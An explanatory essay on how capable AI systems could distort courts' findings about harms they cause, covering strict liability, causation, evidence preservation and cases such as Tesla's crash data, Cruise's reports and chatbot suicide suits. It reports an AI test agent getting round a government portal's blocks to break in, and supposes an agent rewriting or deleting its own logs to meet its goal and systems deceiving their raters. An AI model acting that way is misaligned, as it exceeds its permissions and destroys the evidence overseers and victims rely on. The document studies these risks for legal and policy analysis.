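# How capable AI systems could distort the adjudication of the harms they cause

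## Why sanctions for harm depend on fact-finding

Adjudication is the process by which a court, tribunal or regulator decides what happened and who must answer for it. When a claim alleges that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has injured someone, somebody has to show, as with any other claim, that people suffered harm, that the system caused it, and that a particular person or company should pay. AI systems can also produce or alter much of the material on which the decision rests. They write logs of their own actions, generate realistic images and documents, and draft legal filings and persuasive arguments. Distortion means making, altering, withholding or framing evidence in a way that moves the finding away from what happened.

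The problem matters most for proposals to make AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause, however careful the companies were. Under such a rule, the court does not have to decide whether the company behaved well, but it still has to find out what happened.

### Penalties for harm and penalties for conduct

An outcome-based sanction is a penalty or payment that follows from harm, regardless of how much care the defendant took. A conduct-based sanction follows from an evaluator's judgment that behaviour was bad, whether or not it hurt anyone. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) makes nearly the same distinction between "harm-based" and "act-based" sanctions. His example of an act-based sanction is a fine on a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a safety rule requires, which the hotel owes even if it never has a fire.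 Tort law, by contrast, lets people sue for compensation only after they have been harmed.

One reason to wait for harm before imposing sanctions is that the state often doesn't know which acts are dangerous. If officials cannot tell how likely someone is to step on an exposed live wire, they will struggle to set the right fine for exposing one, whereas an actual injury is evidence of the danger. Another reason is that waiting leaves far fewer cases to handle. Most dangerous behaviour injures nobody, and Shavell guesses that policing the behaviour itself would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does. Both reasons seem to apply to AI, because developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do and a single system may take a vast number of actions.

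Conduct-based sanctions have advantages too. In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski note that they are very common in regulation, and that in a simple model with risk-neutral offenders, conduct-based and harm-based sanctions deter equally well. Shavell shows that this equality fails when the offender has too little money. In his example, an act brings the offender a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off if he didn't do it. A penalty imposed only when harm occurs deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose, since 10 percent of 500 is 50, while a penalty certain to follow the act deters him if he has 50. Harm-based sanctions also work poorly when nobody can tell who caused the harm, as in Shavell's example of food poisoning that victims cannot trace to its source.

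### What strict liability removes from a case

Shavell treats whether a penalty waits for harm and whether it requires fault as separate choices in the design of law enforcement. A negligence suit requires both harm and fault. It begins only after an injury, and the court then decides whether the defendant took enough care. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger, for which the neighbour pays even if he took reasonable precautions. Weil wants similar treatment for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, he objects that current US law requires provable negligence. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) announced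 a talk in which he would propose combining strict liability with compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities, and with punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

The standard economic model makes the attraction precise. In Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, an injurer spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society wants to minimise the total of care and expected harm:

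x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x\*, minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the injurer pays for both, so he minimizes his own expected costs by choosing x\*. A negligence rule can produce the same result, because the injurer is liable only if he takes less care than x\*. Under strict liability, Shavell writes, the courts "need only to observe the harm", but under negligence they must also calculate x\* and observe the care the injurer took.

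In the model, strict liability also has an advantage for precautions that a court cannot see, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court cannot include these in a standard of care, but an injurer who pays for all the harm will still take them when they are worth the cost. Courts may also be unable to see much of what an AI developer does to make a system safe.

"Observe the harm" covers several tasks, though. Shavell defines strict liability as a duty to pay for harm due to an accident that the injurer *causes*, and that definition already contains most of a lawsuit. With fault gone, the court still has to decide:

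- whether the harm occurred;
- what caused it;
- which person or company is the right defendant;
- how much the harm is worth.

An AI system cannot itself be a defendant. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that everywhere the law has ruled on the matter, it classes AI systems as objects, like cars or dogs, which hold no rights or duties. Responsibility for what an object does normally falls on a person or company. The paper also describes scholars who see a "responsibility gap" opening as AI systems act less predictably. Even without such a gap, several companies may be involved in one system, and each has a reason to blame the others.

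Recent legislation keeps most of these tasks. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends product liability to software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Claimants need not prove fault, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The defect requirement makes this a little less strict than the rule for dynamite and leaves room for argument, because a product counts as defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The drafters evidently foresaw that defendants would hold much of the evidence. Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume a defect, though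 the defendant may try to rebut that presumption.

### The argument that reality hits back

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, suggests a further advantage of outcome-based sanctions. Physical reality corrects false beliefs without anyone's judgment, but human evaluators have to judge conduct, and a capable system can fool them. Tying sanctions to real harm might therefore restore the link to reality that judgments of conduct lack.

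The claim about beliefs comes from *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. If a system expects a bridge to hold and the bridge falls, training can use the error to improve the system's predictions. Goals get no such general correction. Yudkowsky says that reality doesn't hit back at a system whose behaviour fits the training objective on the cases tried but departs from it on a wider range. His example is human evolution, which selected hard for leaving descendants and produced a species that invented contraception. His claim is narrower than the version people often repeat, that reality punishes wrong beliefs and never wrong goals.

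Yudkowsky concludes that an AI system's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will, and *A central AI alignment problem* predicts the same failure when systems start to work well far outside their training environments. Both claims are contested, and the researcher who writes as TurnTrout has answered Yudkowsky's essay point by point. The argument for outcome-based sanctions does not depend on these claims. At this stage it uses only Yudkowsky's observation that physical facts expose bad predictions whether or not anybody is judging.

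In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky gives two reasons why evaluators are unreliable. People who rate AI outputs make systematic errors, so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings learns to produce whatever they wrongly rate highly. A system can also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters. His reasoning shows that evaluators can be fooled, but he does not measure how often they are. The argument also applies to law. An inspector who must decide whether a company tested its system responsibly will read documents that the company wrote, perhaps with the system's help.

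Yudkowsky's argument concerns training, but it can be extended to liability. The idea is that a fluent safety report may change an inspector's opinion of a company but cannot make a sick person well, so fluency should stop helping if the company has to pay when people fall ill. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion from incentives, arguing that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI". He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who want tort law mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

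### A court responds to evidence

Courts do not observe the harms they rule on, so a sanction depends on what someone concludes from the evidence. Before a court orders a company to pay, a fact-finder (the judge, jury or official who decides the disputed facts) has listened to witnesses, read documents and decided whom to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives the example of a suspect's presence at the scene of a crime. The prosecution has to prove it, for instance by calling a witness, and success depends on whether the fact-finder thinks the witness truthful and reliable. Illness from contaminated water has to be proved in the same way. Jerome Frank, a US appeals judge, wrote in 1947 that a trial judge tries to reconstruct past events he did not see, and that any such reconstruction is "inherently guessy".

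In terms of Shavell's model, the defendant pays the court's finding of the harm h, which may differ from the actual h. If the defendant can lower that finding for less than it would cost to prevent the harm, it has less reason to take care.

Yudkowsky makes the general form of this objection in the MIRI essay itself. He argues that a reward signal is not reliable ground truth, because a system can obtain it without doing what its operators wanted. He compares this to watching the world through a webcam, where no rule about what the webcam shows can guarantee that the world behind it is safe. A damages award is the same type of signal. The premise that a capable system can fool evaluators was meant as an argument against judging conduct, but it is also, to some extent, an argument against judging harm.

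The objection shows that outcome-based sanctions depend on human judgment, but not that harm is as easy to misrepresent as conduct. Harm may be harder to misrepresent. Shavell observes that a court can often check fairly easily whether someone who sues for a loss suffered it, because losses normally leave evidence, while an accusation of speeding may be impossible to verify. Whether capable AI narrows that difference depends on what happens at each stage of a case.

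### An invented case: the water plant

An invented case makes those stages concrete. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself in pursuit of a goal, controls chemical dosing at a water plant. It gets the dosing wrong, and 400 people fall ill. The harm is worth $50 million, or $125,000 per person on average. Strict liability applies, so nobody needs to argue about whether the company that runs the plant was careful. Between the illness and the payment come roughly these steps:

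1. The victims see doctors, and somebody notices that the illnesses form a cluster.
2. Investigators trace the cluster to the water, and then to the dosing.
3. The victims or a regulator choose a defendant, which could be the company that runs the plant, the developer of the agent or a supplier in between.
4. They secure the records, including dosing logs, sensor readings and the agent's instructions.
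5. Each side offers exhibits, and the court tests whether they are genuine.
6. Lawyers and experts file their arguments and analyses.
7. Advocates put the case to the fact-finder, who decides whether there was harm, what caused it, who is responsible and what it is worth.
8. The court or regulator sets the sanction, and the defendant pays if it has the money.

A failure near the top of the list can make the rest irrelevant. If the town mistakes the outbreak for a stomach virus, nobody sues, and the quality of the court's fact-finding makes no difference. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists the chance that an injurer will never be sued as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation.

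Distortion can enter at any of these steps, and it has three possible sources. An AI system may act on its own initiative, as when the dosing agent rewrites its log because a clean log helps it reach its assigned goal. A company or litigant may use AI as a tool, as when the plant's owner has a model write a scientific-looking report that blames a local restaurant. Or an AI system may make an ordinary error, as when an expert's software misreads a hospital file and drops 60 patients from the count, which lowers the calculated harm by $7.5 million at the average figure.

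The fact-finder might end up equally far from the truth in all three situations, but the remedies differ. A threat of punishment can deter a company from commissioning a false report. It does much less about a misread file, which requires somebody to check the work. The threat's effect on the agent depends on what the agent is pursuing and whether its operator can control it. Some cases are also hard to classify. If the company tells the agent to "minimise legal exposure" and the agent deletes a log, one could reasonably attribute the deletion to the agent's initiative or to the company's use of a tool.

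Most court examples so far involve either people using AI or unintended errors, such as citations to cases that do not exist. These examples are therefore of little use in predicting whether an AI system would distort evidence on its own initiative, and the reasons to expect it have to come mainly from how such systems behave elsewhere.

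## Proving that harm occurred and that an AI system caused it

Before anyone argues about money, the 400 people who fell ill in the water-plant case have to prove that they were harmed, that an AI system was involved, whose system it was, and that it caused their illness. If they fail on even one of these points, the company can win. The victims hold most of the evidence of their illness, but the company holds most of the evidence on the other three points.

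Strict liability also spares the victims from proving fault, but it may simplify adjudication less than it appears to. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) points out that an operator who has to pay without fault will probably try to recover the money from its suppliers, and fault or defect can become the issue in that second dispute. The victims might get paid while the plant's owner and the agent's developer spend years arguing about why the agent chose that dose.

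### Evidence that somebody was harmed

Harm can go unproved because it looks like ordinary misfortune. A sick person knows that she is sick, and her doctor's notes will support her, but she may not know that 399 other people have the same illness or that anything other than bad luck caused it.

Shavell's point that losses normally leave evidence holds much better for some harms than for others. A lot depends on whether there is an independent trace, meaning evidence of the harm that neither the AI system nor its operator made or can alter. A rough sorting looks like this:

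| Harm | Independent traces | What the company usually holds | Why proof may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated water | Hospital records, blood tests, tap samples | Dosing log, sensor readings, the agent's instructions | The outbreak passes for a stomach virus |
| Vehicle or drone crash | Wreckage, injuries, witnesses, street cameras | Sensor data, list of detected objects | The victim may have moved suddenly |
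| Breached server | The victim's logs and backups, if the intruder could not alter them | Record of the agent's task and actions | Nobody reads the logs |
| Small financial losses spread over many people | Bank statements | The pricing or trading decisions that connect the losses | Each loss is too small to investigate |
| Manipulation | What the person later bought, signed or did | The conversation, any tests of what persuades people | The person thinks the choice was her own |
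| Psychological injury | Medical notes, the family's account | The conversation | Other causes were already present |

In the water case, hospital records document the illness whatever the dosing log shows. They also limit how many cases the company can plausibly attribute to other causes. Suppose the water makes 400 people ill and an ordinary stomach virus makes another 100 ill in the same week, so the town's clinics see 500 patients, and no test can tell the two illnesses apart. The chance that the water made any given patient ill is 400 out of 500, or 80 percent. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so each patient meets that standard. To defeat the claims on this ground, the company would have to persuade the court that at least 250 of the 500 would have been ill anyway, when clinic records from earlier years show about 100.

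Some of these traces disappear quickly. Contaminated water may run out of the pipes within days. If nobody samples the tap water in time, the hospital can still show that people were ill, but the best remaining record of what they drank is the plant's own sensor data, which the company and perhaps the agent can edit.

Victims have trouble proving causation when an AI system adds only a little to a common misfortune. Suppose that a popular chatbot raises the yearly rate of some psychological crisis from 10 to 13 per 100,000 users. It has harmed three people in every 100,000, but for any one of the 13, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is 3 in 13, or about 23 percent. If all 13 sue separately on that evidence alone, they all lose, because none can show that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause. The company pays nothing, even if it is strictly liable for the harm it causes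 and has not distorted any evidence.

Collective suits might help, because they can put the whole pattern of harm before a court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated complaints that eight US state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October 2026, the same week as a proposed class action by private plaintiffs. A state can also demand information that no single customer could afford to pursue.

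A case over a suspected poisoning can also fail for lack of proof, even though poisoning ought to leave plenty of traces. James Gates is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 and dropped the case the following April for insufficient evidence. A civil claim needs less proof than a criminal charge, so Gates may still succeed, but ChatGPT's part will matter only if he first establishes what his wife did.

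### Learning that an AI system was involved

When a driverless car hits somebody, the police know from the start that software was driving. It is harder to tell whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent sent a request to a website, and the company running the agent may be the only party that can. In 2026 the Australian government took twelve weeks to find this out.

On 18 June, which was already 19 June in Australia, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. The portal refused it certain information and it found a way round the blocks, as ministers explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Documents tabled in parliament that November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*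 sets out day by day, supply most of the chronology:

- **18 June:** The agent gains access to the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the breach internally, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
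- **15 September:** They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office hears of the breach.
- **6 October:** Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes.

OpenAI itself did not know about the breach for most of this time. It discovered the breach during a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US technology company, in July. It then waited at least four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

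The government had evidence of its own. The agent had entered a government server, and after OpenAI's email arrived, Services Australia reviewed its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. The agency's security testers also helped to confirm the weakness. The agency could perhaps have discovered the intrusion without the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Even if the agency had found the intrusion, its logs might not have identified the intruder. The published chronology doesn't settle whether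 the logs would have shown that it was an AI agent or that it was OpenAI's, and OpenAI held the agent's instructions.

Such logs also may not count as an independent trace. According to OpenAI's email, the agent could run commands on the server and had created a small test file there. An intruder with that much access may be able to edit logs on the same machine, unless the agency keeps copies elsewhere. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had deleted data, and nothing in the chronology suggests that it touched the logs.

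The company's account also seems to have influenced the first official description of the harm. In a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September, officials wrote that there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Their wording closely follows an email OpenAI had sent eight days earlier. The description may well be right, and ministers later called the impact minor. But the agency was still reviewing its logs on the day of the briefing, so the government had to rely at least partly on the word of the company whose agent had broken in.

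Until then AI companies could decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament. In Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Albanese promises to make reporting compulsory through legislation planned for 2027. The recommendation behind this promise was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A legal deadline could have shortened the four weeks that OpenAI spent checking facts, but shortening the nearly eight weeks before it noticed the breach would have required closer monitoring. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off when a model under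 test uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that OpenAI had recently alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

People can also blame an AI system for something it did not do. An employee who opened the wrong valve at the water plant has reason to say the agent opened it, and the company would need reliable records to show otherwise.

### Finding the system and the company behind it

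Even if the victims learn that an agent controlled the dosing, it might run on one company's model, inside a second company's control software, using readings from a third company's sensors. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024), in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*, point out that these companies' roles vary from product to product and that contracts between them can shift the liability. The victims usually will not have seen those contracts, and each company knows its own component best.

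National borders make this harder. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the law has not settled whether the American developer shares it. Tran also discusses an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. His claim did not go ahead, but Tran uses it to show that even a dispute over one person's reputation can raise difficult questions about which court has jurisdiction and which country's law applies.

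Tran also sorts cross-border risks by their complexity and by how long a response takes. Insurers can most easily handle harms with identifiable victims, a known location and measurable losses. This partly matches the sorting by independent traces, but plentiful traces don't always identify a defendant. If trading agents from 50 firms set off a market crash, exchanges and banks would hold millions of records, but a court might still be unable to decide whose agent started it.

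### Getting from the system's action to the injury

Fernández Llorca and colleagues asked how hard it would be to prove causation even if the defendant handed over its documentation, training data and logs. In the first of their invented cases, a street-cleaning robot drives into a colourful pushchair standing in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, and slightly injures the baby. The robot's vision system may have mistaken the pushchair for part of the banner, but vandals could also have put stickers on the banner to confuse it, or somebody could have jammed the sensors or hacked a control unit. If the vision system was at fault, the cause could be, for example, a software update that made the robot disregard doubtful obstacles, or the operator's failure to install a patch.

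If the pushchair is missing from the robot's list of detected objects and the raw sensor data look sound, an expert can show that the robot failed to detect it and that jamming is unlikely. But she cannot rule out that the pushchair's brake was off and it rolled into the robot's path. The manufacturer may also be able to show that the same robot stops correctly in almost the same scene under slightly different light, because small changes in what such a system perceives can greatly change what it does.

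The second case involves a delivery drone that lands on a child who has run towards it. If the drone keeps a list of moving obstacles and the child isn't on it, the expert has good evidence of a defect. If the child is on the list, the expert has to examine the route planning and the controls. Some drones might use a single model that turns sensor readings directly into rotor commands, leaving no list to inspect. The expert may then find correlations between possible causes and the accident but no clear causal link. The third case involves a school robot that supports autistic children and adapts its behaviour to each child. Testing another robot of the same type could mislead the expert, since the two can come to behave differently if they keep learning in different places.

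The paper's examples are somewhat dated, and it deliberately leaves out harm done purely by software. But all the difficulties it describes arise even when nobody has hidden or altered a record, so a company that wanted to distort the evidence would start with an advantage.

A model's opacity matters more or less depending on what the claimant has to prove. To show that the dosing agent was defective, or that its developer was careless, someone may have to explain why the agent chose the wrong dose. Under strict liability, the victims need to show only that the agent ordered the dose and that the dose made them ill. The chemical supplier's invoices might show that the plant had used five times its normal amount, and the patients' injuries might match that chemical. If the victims could also prove that the agent controlled the pump, they could win without anyone understanding why it chose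 that dose.

### Suits over chatbot conversations before suicides

A claimant cannot take the same shortcut when a system does harm through what it writes. The harm depends on how the text affected a person's thinking, and in the suicide cases that person can no longer testify.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matt and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life. They have produced chat logs that they claim show it validating his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies this. Hindustan Times reports that its lawyers responded that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death, Adam's own misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT contributed to the harm in whole or in part.

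In its answer, OpenAI disputes both what led to Adam's death and whether it is responsible. These are separate disputes because a company might escape liability for a use it could not have foreseen, even if the conversations played a part in the death. The logs are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote and what OpenAI might have noticed, but weaker evidence of what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had written something else.

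These remain allegations. The latest step described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is an order coordinating *Raine* with 11 other suits in San Francisco, after a January 2026 hearing. Five of the eight suits in the original request for coordination concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

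*Garcia v. Character Technologies* ended without an answer to the same question. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot made by Character.AI, and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected a request to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. Her ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the allegations were true. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google settled it along with four other cases. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the terms were not immediately available.

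Because the case settled, no judge or jury weighed the chatbot's influence against the mental health problems for which Sewell's parents had hired a therapist. The settlement doesn't show that the chatbot caused his death, since defendants also settle to avoid expense and publicity. It also leaves later families without a finding to cite.

Plaintiffs can try to rule out rival causes. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that police found no history of mental illness or family conflict, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also say that investigators named his long philosophical discussions with an AI system as a contributing factor. A court that accepted this would have fewer alternative explanations to consider. But the description of the police findings comes from the family,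 and a teenager may have troubles that nobody around him has noticed.

Physical evidence plays a larger part in a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for coming off her medicine in about 25 days. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, as summarised in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, a post-mortem test found the drug at about one-fifth of the minimum usual therapeutic level. OpenAI produced neither the examiner's finding nor the test result, so they independently support the claim that Wan had too little of the drug in her body when she died. The court will have to use her conversations with ChatGPT to find out why she stopped taking it.

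Her parents also allege that ChatGPT urged Wan to keep the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed her falling drug level. If so, the chatbot helped prevent the creation of independent evidence, although nothing in the allegation implies that it was trying to protect itself or OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the claims as contested and reports that OpenAI had not yet answered them in court.

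### The European proposal to presume causation

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made part of this proof easier in fault-based claims. Narayanan and Potkewitz describe its two main elements as a presumption of causality, which the defendant could rebut, and a duty on providers of high-risk systems to disclose documentation and logs. If a provider had broken a relevant duty, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the system's output, but the claimant would still have had to show that the output led to the harm. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, though the revised Product Liability Directive went ahead.

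The presumption might have helped the parents of the baby in the pushchair, who would otherwise have to prove that some failure by the robot's maker caused what the robot did. It would have helped a family in the Raines' position less, because they already have a transcript of the chatbot's output, and their hardest task is to prove how that output affected the person who read it.

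## Securing the records of what the system did

Somebody has to secure the water company's records of what the dosing agent did before they change or disappear. Evidence can be lost without bad faith. For example, a controller may overwrite old readings to save space, a developer may replace the model with a newer version, or an insurer may scrap a wrecked car.

### The records and who keeps them

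An investigator at the plant would want at least these:

| Record | What it could show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The commands the agent sent to the pump, and when | The plant's operator or the supplier of the control software |
| Transcript | People's instructions to the agent, its replies and sometimes its written reasoning | The operator or the model's developer |
| Sensor data | Flow and chemical levels in the pipes | The operator or the sensor maker |
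| Model version and settings | Which model was running that day, and what it had permission to do | The developer and the operator |
| Staff messages and alarms | What people noticed, and how they responded | Every company involved |

No single type of record is enough to explain what happened. Suppose the action log shows that the agent ordered five times the normal dose. The sensor data may show that a faulty probe was reporting almost no chemical in the water, and the transcript may show that a manager had told the agent to ignore the usual limit. The model version also matters, because an expert who tests a later version may see different behaviour.

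Records of what an AI system did are often scattered. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, the electronic-evidence lawyer Ralph Losey points out that one incident may leave traces in the model's environment, the software that coordinates the agents, cloud services, outside platforms and the security tools that staff used after the alarm. Investigators also need the agent identities, permissions and model versions to connect one entry with another. If they use AI to reconstruct events, Losey says they should preserve that work too.

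Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would make the log the main evidence for deciding who pays. One of his examples is a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would have a court use the log to answer four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
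- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Did the act fall within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation?

If the agent chose the sponsorship to reach the man's goal, the companies behind the agent may be liable for letting it make large commitments unchecked. If it dropped his goal and pursued another, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Under this approach, a few missing or false entries in the agent's records could change who is liable.

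### The order of the work

An investigator has four jobs, and doing them out of order can ruin the evidence:

1. Preserve the records. She tells everyone who might hold some to stop routine deletion, and takes the equipment out of use.
2. Copy them. She makes an exact duplicate and works on that, so that a mistake doesn't damage the original.
3. Verify the copy against an outside source. At the plant this could be an independent trace such as the chemical supplier's invoices.
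4. Interpret the records, by asking what the agent did and why.

Interpreting the records comes last because an expert can give a convincing account based on an incomplete file. Preserving them is urgent, and ordinary people can get it wrong. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) covers a webinar in which the lawyer Mike Nelson advised Tesla owners who have a serious accident to ask their insurer to put the car on hold, because the insurer will probably want to write it off.

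### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

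The car saved what its cameras had detected as a data package called a collision snapshot. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla immediately after the crash, and Tesla's headquarters sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

Four years later, Tesla told the claimants that it did not have the snapshot. It had found the forward-facing video and some diagnostic logs. It searched its index for the numbers that identified the car's Autopilot computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the package. In May 2024 it told the court that it had already produced everything.

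The claimants got the data because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept two computers from the car. About two months after the crash, an officer had taken them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data for him and told him it was corrupted. The claimants obtained both computers in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a forensic engineer on the claimants' side explained that this would start automatic processes that could put the snapshot at risk. The claimants instead had a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, work from a forensic copy, which also captures files marked for deletion but not yet overwritten. Within minutes he found the crucial data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

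Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. The claimants asked the court to enter judgment against the company without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused both requests in its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla negligent but did not find that it had wilfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy it. The claimants also had the data in time to prepare for trial, so she ordered Tesla to pay only the fees and costs that its failure had caused.

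But a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database, Thadani and Siddiqui report. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. A person can delete a file without meaning to keep it from a court, so the testimony and the judge's finding can both be right.

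The two sides still disagreed after the data was recovered. A video that greentheonly made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. A car travelling at 62 mph would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Smith argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The claimants' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

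In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded about $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The claimants defended the verdict in September 2026 (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026), and on 9 November Tesla was still asking the appeals court to vacate it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

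The missing data may have cost Tesla far more than the judge's order did. An anonymous source familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", though that is one person's opinion about a jury. The claimants needed a lot of luck to get that far. The police had kept the computers for five years, nothing had overwritten the snapshot, and the claimants found somebody who could read it. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access, so he could not extract the data after a similar crash today.

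### Cruise's reports to regulators

In the Cruise case, the recording existed and the company knew what it showed. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it that part of the video either, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

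The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, concluded in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Staff had planned to rely on the full video to show what happened, but internet problems interfered with it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that staff had intended to deceive the regulators.

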